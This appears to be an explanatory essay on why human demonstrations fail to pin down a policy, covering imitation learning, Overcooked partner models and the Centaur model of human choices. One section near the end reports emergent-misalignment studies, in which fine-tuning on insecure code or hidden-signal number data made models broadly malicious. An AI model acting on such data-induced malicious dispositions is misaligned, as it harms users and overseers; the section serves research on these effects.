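| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

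In both worlds, the expert's action makes the next x equal to 0 and the next y equal to 0.2y. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, x stays at 0, and both experts choose u = −0.6y and v = 0. The records are then identical in both worlds, so even unlimited demonstrations cannot show which world the learner is in.

Suppose a small error has moved x to 0.001. The learner copies the recorded response to y and adds some multiple ax in response to x. The next x will be (1.4 + a)x in World 1 and (a − 0.9)x in World 2. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the error grow by 15 percent a step in either world and pass 1 after 50 steps. A learner that guesses World 1 and copies that world's expert does perfectly if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the error passes 4 after ten steps.

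A policy that did nothing would be safe in both worlds. In World 1, the effect of y on x normally keeps x in check, but the expert's recorded action cancels that effect. A learner that copies the action therefore also needs the right response to x, which the demonstrations don't contain.

A learner could copy these linear rules exactly and never make the first error. The full construction therefore adds a second region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only estimate. Any mistake in the estimate moves x away from 0.

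By the main theorem, the error in use over H steps can be at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. For 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. If doubling the data halves the training error, a learner needs twice as much data for every 14 extra steps to keep this lower bound from rising.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how actions change the state and can't practise. It also assumes that the imitator's average action is a smooth function of the current state and that any added noise has the same distribution in every state. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds for any learning method. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that exponential growth is unavoidable for any kind of policy if disturbances can grow without control and the state has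 enough dimensions.

They also trained networks on their difficult system. With ordinary cloning, validation loss fell throughout training while the error when the policy was run rose, and random actions did better than any learned policy. Policies that output a sequence of actions without checking the state in between avoided exponential growth in error. They attribute this to the system's tendency to settle when left alone.

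Broader demonstrations can also prevent the problem. If the expert's states spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a line, the error in use exceeds the training error by a factor that grows only linearly with H. This is some reason for optimism about human data, because human drivers wobble and their records probably contain many small corrections, although they may still include no examples of driving on the verge.

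### Equally good actions

Some methods learn the *value* of each action, meaning the total reward the expert would earn after taking it, and derive a policy from those values instead of copying actions directly. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that such a method can have an error that never shrinks, however many demonstrations it is given.

A small example with the same dimensions as theirs shows how. A commuter chooses between a left and a right road, then makes one more choice on whichever road she took. Both choices on the left road get her to work on time, but one of the two on the right road makes her late. She knows which one, so she would be on time by either road. The two roads therefore have equal value, but she always goes left.

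The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which choice is correct on the right-hand road. The commuter's records fit both. A policy based only on value has to treat equally good roads alike, so it takes the right-hand road half the time. Once there, it can do no better than guess in the worst case, so it is late on a quarter of its trips. A million more records of the commuter going left would not improve this.

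Ordinary cloning would copy "left" and always be on time. The failure therefore depends on restricting the learner to policies it can derive from the candidate value functions. The theorem also assumes that the learner has only offline demonstrations and no prior information except that the expert's value function is one of the candidates. Viano and colleagues prove a different limit for offline methods in general. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations these methods need grows with the number of states, even with only two candidate value functions. More data can eventually overcome this limit, but not the earlier failure.

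The permanent error goes away if the demonstrations cover enough of the states, or if the learner queries the expert about the states it reaches. Many models of people also derive choices from values, so their predictions could have the same problem. For example, a model that gives equally good options equal probability will mispredict anyone who habitually chooses one of them.

### Cloned partners in Overcooked

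A human model's ambiguity can also affect another system trained with it. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. One cook was a program that learned by trial and error with a human model as its partner.

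The cloned human models learned from recorded games between pairs of people, about 30 in each of four kitchens. The learning cook can lead the human model into states missing from those games, and may then adapt to whatever the model happens to do there.

Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering. They designed situations in which a sensible cook's next move was obvious, and ran each one 50 times to see how often the program made that move. Some tests used unusual states, such as a finished soup on the counter. Others used an unusual partner, such as one who insists on delivering soup while the program's cook is in the way. The rest required memory, for example to respond to a partner who has stopped playing by taking over the work.

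They tried three remedies:

- *A better human model.* They replaced the cloned partner with a theory-of-mind model, which lists the tasks to do, chooses one and plans a route. Its parameters control such things as how far it looks ahead and how often it pauses.
- *More varied partners.* The program trained with a population of human models, usually 20, instead of one.
- *More varied states.* Training games began from states that had occurred in the human games, instead of from the usual start.

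They also measured each program's average reward with 20 other human models, half cloned and half theory-of-mind. None of the trained programs scored above 65 percent on the tests.

Starting training from varied states improved almost every group of test scores, but average reward stayed the same with cloned partners and fell with theory-of-mind partners. Training with a population of cloned models improved both measures, while a population of theory-of-mind models had no effect or made results worse. Knott and colleagues suggest that the theory-of-mind models may have been too varied for the program to learn from. Training with a single theory-of-mind partner led to better performance in unusual states than training with a single cloned one, but this advantage disappeared when training started from varied states. Average reward was nearly identical for the two, so it would not have revealed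 the difference.

A population of ten cloned and ten theory-of-mind models did about as well on the tests as 20 cloned models and earned more reward. But all the extra reward came from one kitchen, and the partners used to measure it were also a mixture of cloned and theory-of-mind models.

The human models were also evaluated on the tests. The table shows the results for the best cloned model and the best-fitting theory-of-mind model in each kitchen, averaged over the four kitchens.

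| Measure | Cloned model | Theory-of-mind model |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | 21% | 81% |
| Unusual partners | 45% | 74% |
| Unusual partners, memory required | 29% | 53% |
| Average reward | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The cloned model earned 92 percent as much reward as the theory-of-mind model but passed only about a quarter as many of the tests in unusual states. Average reward weights each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary games, and a cook with a reliable routine rarely reaches unusual ones. If an unusual situation ruined one game in 200, the average would fall by only 0.5 percent. Early trials with real people did not solve the problem, because players varied so much that a clear result would have required a very large sample.

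The table shows which model behaves sensibly, but that model may not be the one that behaves most like a person. Nobody recorded what people do in these tests, and real players presumably fail some of them. The tests also suit a planner, because the researchers chose situations where planning gives an obvious answer. A fair comparison of the two as human models would put people in the same situations and score how well each model predicts what they do. Still, the cloned models' low scores are a good reason to distrust them as partners outside ordinary play.

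### When ambiguity is harmless

A disagreement between policies that fit the demonstrations does no harm if the states where they disagree never occur. The cautious driver always brakes at mark 12, so a model that predicts her approaches needn't be right about mark 16. More generally, if a fraction p of all runs reach such states, and a run can lose at most R, then the expected loss from the disagreement is at most pR. If p is one in a million and R is 100 steps, this bound is 0.0001 steps.

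But a delivery robot that relies on the model may create the situation at mark 16 that never occurred in the records, so the modeller has to estimate p with the robot in place.

New states may also cause no trouble, if the policies that fit the demonstrations agree on what to do in them. The second camera never filmed mark 14, but the only threshold policy that fits its records brakes there. Such agreement is only as reliable as the model class, as the side road at marks 7 and 8 showed.

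Finally, the policies may disagree in ways that don't affect the result. Viano and colleagues compared two learners that could query the expert in a simulated problem with many equally good policies. One learned the expert's actions, and the other learned only enough about their value to earn the same reward. The value-based learner matched the expert's reward much sooner, although its trajectories never became more like the expert's. That difference would matter if the goal were to predict the expert's actions.

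Disagreement between the fitting policies matters to a planner if it changes the planner's decision. Suppose the delivery robot pulls out only if the predicted probability that the driver will brake is at least 95 percent. If the policies give probabilities between 20 and 60 percent, the robot waits under all of them. If they give probabilities between 90 and 99 percent, they disagree much less, but the robot's decision depends on which policy the modeller happened to choose.

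## Evidence from models trained on millions of human choices

The cloned cooks in Overcooked learned from a small number of games. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million human choices, so it gives a better idea of how much ambiguity a very large amount of human data can remove. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled this dataset and used it to train Centaur.

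They chose 160 experiments whose trial-by-trial data were public and could be turned into text without losing much information. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session. It gives the instructions and then, for each trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened. Many of the experiments are *bandit* tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Others test memory, category learning or planning.

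For a model like Centaur, the state is the whole transcript up to the current choice. Two people rarely produce the same long transcript, so the model nearly always has to generalise to a new state, even in a familiar experiment.

### How Centaur did on new people and new tasks

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on a large amount of text. Binz and colleagues then *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on a narrower dataset, and computed the loss only on participants' responses.

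Fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and added *low-rank adapters*. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, and an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to W. The first has r columns and the second has r rows, where r is the *rank*. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers, but a rank-8 adapter contains only 128,000. The rank limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point, so it is one measure of capacity. Centaur's adapters have rank 8 and add 0.15 percent to the number of parameters.

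The table gives the average loss in nats for Centaur, for Llama without fine-tuning, and for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

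For the first test, the researchers set aside a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

The second test used a planning task in which people travel in search of rewards, with magic carpets in place of the spaceships and planets in the training data. In the third, people chose among three options. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, so this test arguably falls between cases in the training data. The psychologists' model did little better than guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10. Its parameters came from a two-option task, so the comparison mainly shows that this particular model transferred badly.

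Logical reasoning was the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues had kept all such experiments out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning helped, but Centaur's loss of 1.65 means that it typically assigned a probability of only 19 percent to the person's response. Centaur also beat Llama on six other kinds of experiment, although the difference on one, a long sequential decision task, could have been due to chance.

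These tests all gave Centaur the person's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also fed Centaur's own choices back into the transcript, a setup in which one error could lead to others. On a two-option bandit task, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. On the planning task, its simulated players varied in strategy much as people do. This is encouraging, but Psych-101 includes both kinds of task, so the simulations don't show how Centaur would behave in an unfamiliar one.

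### Psych-201

A larger collection, Psych-201, now makes broader tests possible. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that it contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. It covers more ages and nationalities than Psych-101 and adds tasks from fields such as psycholinguistics, like judging whether a string of letters is a real word.

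*Post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into a useful assistant, made models worse at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but it has grown in recent models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Overconfidence about people's erratic choices can't be the whole explanation, because the models' most probable answer matched the person's choice less often than it did before post-training. Overconfidence alone should have left that match rate unchanged.

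Further training can also help. After fine-tuning, Centaur predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data. The standard error is 0.10, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, to the transcript barely changed the fit (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). Perhaps a person's earlier choices already reveal most of what those details would.

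### Similar fit, different results on unseen experiments

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Their main comparison uses eight that can process equally long transcripts. Five are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three are Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. All eight had rank-16 adapters and were trained on the full training set.

On new participants in familiar experiments, the average loss ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 nats, a spread of 0.028. On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were absent from the training data, it ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the person's choice of 58 to 60 percent in the familiar experiments and 36 to 45 percent in the unseen ones.

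A modeller who accepted any model within 0.03 nats of the best would have accepted all eight. From the familiar experiments, they would have had little reason to expect that some would do much worse elsewhere.

Oh and Gobet also varied the rank of the adapters and found that a higher rank can make up for a smaller model. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters and rank 64 had a loss of 0.513, about the same as the 0.516 of a model 23 times larger with rank 4. To match their reproduction of Centaur, a model needed 8 billion parameters at rank 4 but only 0.6 billion at rank 32. They tested unseen experiments only at rank 16, so it isn't known whether the small rank-64 model would match the larger rank-4 model on those. I think that comparison would be more revealing than the published one, because the two models are so different but fit the familiar experiments almost equally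 well.

Adding more participants brought diminishing returns. Oh and Gobet started with a sixteenth of the data and doubled the training set four times, which reduced their largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats. If the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, all further doublings together would reduce the loss by only about 0.03 nats.

The researchers varied only the number of participants in each experiment. Every subset, even the smallest, included all 160 experiments, so we can't tell from these figures what more kinds of experiment would add. The researchers chose this design to separate the quantity of data from its range, and they suspect that the range matters more.

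### What the comparison can show

The comparison shows that near-equal fit did not guarantee near-equal performance elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the data did not determine which policy to choose, because the eight models did not all come from one model class. They differ in size, and the two families were pretrained on different text.

Those differences account for much of the spread. The table shows how many nats a tenfold increase in size takes off the loss.

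| Models | Familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted people's behaviour better than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 removed most of this advantage in the familiar experiments but left more than four-fifths of it in the unseen ones. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the unseen ones.

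The unseen experiments were also harder, and their higher losses left more room for models to differ. As a share of the average loss, the spread was about 5 percent in the familiar experiments and 27 percent in the unseen ones. This fivefold increase is smaller than the ninefold increase in nats.

A difference in loss is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, because models with equal losses can still predict different choices.

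A cleaner test would follow D'Amour and colleagues by fine-tuning a single model with different random seeds, then comparing the predictions choice by choice in unseen experiments. This needn't take much computing, since each of Oh and Gobet's models took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one graphics processor.

### Does Centaur use the task or the person's habits?

A person who has pressed the left key nine times in ten will probably press it again. A model can predict this without knowing what the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They separated information about the task from the record of past choices. In some tasks, Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a task description, while in others it did worse than those models once the past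 choices were removed.

Past choices are legitimate evidence about a person. Suppose half of a group choose left 90 percent of the time and the other half choose right 90 percent of the time. A model that treats everyone alike can't get its average loss below 0.693 nats per choice, but a model that has inferred which half a person belongs to can reach 0.325. Binz and colleagues fitted each psychologists' model with one set of parameters for all participants, which put those models at this disadvantage. Relying on past choices is a shortcut only if the model still does so when the task changes and the habit no longer applies.

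Binz and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their own checks. When Centaur predicted each choice in two experiments without the other choices as input, it did about as well as the psychologists' models, rather than clearly better.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They did this in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

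Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks when only the choices were left in the text, and on all four when the instructions were missing or misleading. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must have been using some of what they removed.

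The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and the people in these transcripts were never told to choose J. Their earlier choices do not follow the instruction, so a good model should predict that their later choices will not either. A more informative test would give people new instructions and check whether Centaur predicts how their behaviour changes.

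Liu and Ding call the problem overfitting, but a model that had only memorised its training data should do badly on new participants, and Centaur doesn't. Ding told the news site Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that such a problem can go undetected when training and test data contain the same shortcuts. That seems right, so "shortcut" is a better term. Ding also said the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

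### Masking the transcript in 27 experiments

Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of these tests on their own eight models. They divided the transcript into instructions, stimuli (what the person sees on each trial), feedback and past choices, then removed information in stages. In the middle stage, they reduced the instructions to a list of the possible responses. They also kept the layout of each trial but made its content vague, so "a big black triangle" became "a shape" and a payout became "some points".

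They measure the share of learned information that survives by

R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original),

where k is the number of options, L is the loss and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. For example, with two options and an original loss of 0.493, an altered loss of 0.593 gives an R of 0.5. The table shows the averages over 27 experiments.

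| What the model sees | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, vague stimuli and feedback | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduces the models' accuracy only a little, but removing the content of the stimuli and feedback lowers it below its level before they were trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain the models' accuracy.

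This is good evidence that their models use the content, but it doesn't measure how much past choices could predict. A model trained only on past choices could always score about 0 by guessing, so past choices can't carry negative information. The values are negative because the models had never seen transcripts like these and made confident mistakes, so part of the drop comes from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

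Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three randomly chosen objects. The order of trials carries no information about this task, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people chose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in this case. Both results are what one would hope for, but a model that ignored the earlier trials would also pass the first test.

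### How far the findings conflict

The two sides agree about instructions more than their conclusions suggest. Liu and Ding found that Centaur does well without instructions, and Oh and Gobet found that their own models lose only 16 percent of what they had learned when instructions are removed. One reason may be that each experiment in Psych-101 has its own instructions and style of stimuli, so a model can use either to identify the experiment. The data don't show what the model should do if only the instructions change.

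The findings on past choices conflict more directly, but some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured success. Xie and Zhu, like Liu and Ding, mostly asked whether Centaur still beats a psychologists' model, while Oh and Gobet asked how much accuracy remains. For example, if the psychologists' model has a loss of 0.60 in a task with two options, and Centaur has a loss of 0.45 with the full transcript and 0.55 with only the choices, Centaur still beats the psychologists' model but has lost 41 percent of its advantage over guessing.

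The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Xie and Zhu examined four experiments, as did Liu and Ding. Oh and Gobet confirm that past choices alone are enough for good predictions in two of the tasks Xie and Zhu studied, but say that this isn't true on average across the 27 tasks they examined themselves. In four of the 27, the models did improve at some stage when more information was missing.

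Nobody has run the larger set of tests on Centaur itself. It has five times as many parameters as Oh and Gobet's largest model, and adapters of half the rank, so it may rely on different cues. For now, it seems likely that models of this kind use the stimuli and feedback in most tasks and rely heavily on past choices in some. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider programme.

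### Does good prediction reveal how people think?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Their published claim is fairly modest, since they leave turning the model into a theory to future research. But they think a model that predicts people's behaviour in so many settings can help researchers find such a theory, and they give an example.

In an experiment on consumer choice, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra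 parameters, so lower is better.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new model that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and how it works is easy to understand.

I think this is the best argument for Centaur's scientific value. It only requires Centaur's predictions to show that some choices are more predictable than the current theory implies, which they can do even if Centaur does not think like a person. However, the example's dataset had fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers revised their model after looking at the same choices they used to score it. Another model might explain those choices equally well, so the weighted average needs to be tested on new people.

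Critics mainly object that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) praises Psych-101 but argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism. Theories such as ACT-R and Soar, which specify how memory and decision-making work, rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to predict this pattern if it were in the data.

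Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. In one game, Centaur correctly predicted 64 percent of people's choices but only 35 percent of those made by an artificial player with similar statistics, so the trained model is better at predicting human behaviour. But Orr and colleagues are talking about what the method could learn from other data, and I think they're right about that. The model class has enough capacity to fit behaviour that no real person shows, so its success with real people is not strong evidence for any particular account of how they think.

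They also point out that most participants didn't do the experiments in the written form given to Centaur. The originals often had pictures and time limits, which the transcripts replace with words. In one kind of experiment, people must press a key for some signals but not others, which is hard mainly because they have to be quick. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions.

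*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) adds that the original tests were too easy to be informative. It reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment, and argues that a model might pass such tests and still explain nothing.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting the brain activity of 94 people doing the planning task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly strong matches from models with no training on that task, which weakens the case for treating the brain results as a sign of shared mental processes. The paper also reports that some other language models, when given a description of the task, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The comparison covered only one task, so it doesn't show that Centaur's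 broader record is easy to match.

Da Pelo and colleagues make the more general point that many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. This is also a form of non-identifiability, because even if the data fixed a person's policy in every possible state, they would not show how the person arrives at each choice. Evidence such as response times can narrow the possibilities, since two processes that lead to the same choice may take different amounts of time. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices where Centaur's predictions were more uncertain, and that this uncertainty predicted response times better than the psychologists' models did. But any model that is good at estimating which choices are hard could predict response times equally well.

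Oh and Gobet suggest the more limited use of estimating how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a theory could improve. The eight models' similar losses may mean that they are close to the limit of how well people's choices can be predicted. But all eight learned from the same data by the same method, so a better method might find patterns that they all missed. Oh and Gobet trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

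## What picks one policy when the data do not

Training favours some policies in the consistent set over others. When a parked van hid marks 7 to 14 from the camera, 256 lookup tables fitted the records, and 247 of them switched between braking and carrying on more than once. Training a network would probably never produce most of these. The size of the consistent set may therefore be a poor guide to how well the fitted policy predicts, which is probably the best reason not to worry much about non-identifiability. Large networks often predict well on new data from the same source as their training data, even though many other functions fit the training data equally well.

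### Why networks favour simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more such settings than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. If a simple function fits the data, a network is therefore likely to learn it, even when nobody has restricted the model class.

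The driver example shows roughly how strong this effect can be. She carries on at mark 6 and brakes at mark 15, so every table that fits must switch an odd number of times between those marks. Suppose each extra switch makes a table 100 times less probable.

| Switches | Tables that fit | Share if all tables are equally likely | Share if each switch divides the probability by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
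| 1 | 9 | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 84 | 32.8% | 0.09% |
| 5 or more | 163 | 63.7% | Under 0.0001% |

A learner with this preference almost always returns one of the nine threshold rules, although its model class contains all the tables. The preference does not separate those nine, because each switches only once, starting to brake at a different mark from 7 to 15. A real network might favour the middle of the gap, but that would be a property of the network and not evidence about the driver.

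There is good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks with image tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that the preference exists even before training, and describes work by Teney and others in which building it into networks improved their performance.

The preference suits some data better than others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes research that traces the preference to the ReLU, a standard network component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. According to that research, networks with ReLUs are close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data, where each record is a row of numbers. Many records of human choices are tabular, including the pairs of gambles in the 2015 prediction competition.

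The same paper points out that the newer explanations, which concern the simplicity of individual functions, have no proof comparable to those in classical learning theory. The classical proofs show that methods generalise well when the model class as a whole is simple, and they include the bounds that depend on |Π|, the number of policies in the class. Even these proofs cover only new cases from the same source as the training data.

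### When the simplest policy is wrong

A preference for simple policies helps only if people behave simply in the relevant states. Suppose again that the driver brakes at marks 7 and 8, where a side road joins, carries on from 9 to 11 and brakes from 12 onwards, so her policy switches three times. If all 256 tables were equally likely, hers would have a probability of 1 in 256, but the preference in the table above lowers this to about 1 in 90,000. More footage of the visible marks can't correct this, because policies that fit equally well keep their prior odds.

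People also depart from simple rules in ways that many datasets wouldn't show. Most people would decline a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $100, although taking it and declining it have the same expected value. If a modeller recorded only choices in which one option was far better than the other, the rule "choose the higher expected value" might fit every record. The rule would then predict that people are indifferent between taking the bet and declining it.

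Defenders of the preference can point to its record. If networks with a certain design have predicted people well in many kinds of situation missing from their training data, that is a reason to expect them to do so again. But finding this out requires a record of what people did in those situations. The argument is strongest when the new situation resembles the recorded ones, and a driver's habits at one side road may not resemble anything in that record.

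### How pretraining extends a narrow lesson

Centaur and similar models of human behaviour are fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, and their predictions outside the fine-tuning data still depend heavily on what that model learned in pretraining. In the Psych-201 tests, for example, fine-tuning almost removed the advantage of larger models in familiar experiments, but they kept most of it in unseen experiments.

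Pretraining can also lead a model to generalise from narrow training much more broadly than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful or malicious answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions, most of which were unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o never gave such answers before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, the newest model they fine-tuned, the rate of harmful or malicious answers was about 50 percent.

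A policy that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before would fit the 6,000 examples, and so would one that is malicious in general. The examples contain only programming requests, so they can't determine which is right, and training produced something between the two. The model gave malicious answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer in the form of code, which made the questions look more like the training data.

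In another experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching. The answers were the same as before, but fine-tuning on them didn't make the model broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad change depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. This seems plausible, because a language model's pretraining text probably portrays people who secretly put flaws in others' code as malicious in other ways too. The broad change also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't require post-training.

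*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning uses with each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4 percent.

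The narrow policy also seems hard to reach by ordinary training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but was clearly less harmful elsewhere. In most of their experiments, including those with other data, a better fit to the narrow task went with more harm outside it. They also predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in harmfulness across questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The rest must depend on other things, including the fine-tuning data, since different narrow datasets led to different results on the same questions.

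Other researchers doubt that the effect is so robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could make a model misaligned and then aligned again over repeated cycles. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad generalisation contested, and reports that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the experiments that blocked and strengthened internal directions are still good evidence that pretraining shapes what a model does outside its fine-tuning data.

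A modeller may not be able to foresee these effects by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

These studies all measure how an assistant behaves, and none tests how well a model predicts people, but the same mechanism could affect a model of human behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on laboratory choices may change its predictions about people in traffic or at work, and we couldn't tell from the laboratory records whether those predictions had improved. Centaur predicted people better after fine-tuning, even in experiments outside its training data, so such changes can be improvements.

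### Pretraining on a psychological theory

A modeller can also choose what to train the network on before using any human data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) first trained a network on the predictions of a psychological theory. The task, the same as in the prediction competitions of 2015 and 2018, was to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles.

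Their theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), one of the most successful models of such choices at the time. It starts from the difference in expected value between the two gambles and adds four psychological tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome and treating all outcomes as equally likely.

The method has three steps:

1. Generate a large number of new gambles and calculate BEAST's prediction for each. Bourgin and colleagues made about 100,000 pairs in the style of the 2015 competition and 85,000 in the style of 2018.
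2. Train a neural network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Fine-tune the network on real human choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it has learned.

The competition datasets contained only 90 and 210 pairs of gambles. The table gives the average squared error in the predicted share of people, multiplied by 100.

| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | not reported |
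| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.48 |

An error of 7.39 means a typical prediction misses by about 27 percentage points, and an error of 0.53 means it misses by about 7. On so little data, the ordinary network's bias toward simple functions did not make up for its lack of knowledge about how people choose. The pretrained network also beat BEAST, so it had learned something from the human choices that was missing from the theory.

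The paper reports a 16 percent improvement over BEAST for 2018, but by its own figures that is the improvement over the competition winner, and the improvement over BEAST is 31 percent. Both percentages should be treated with caution, because the researchers also showed that BEAST's measured error varies a lot between random samples of 210 pairs.

They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 pairs. They set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest, with and without pretraining on BEAST.

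| Pairs of gambles with human data | Reduction in squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| About 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With the least data, the squared error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without it. With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the theory made almost no difference to the final predictions, although it still sped up training.

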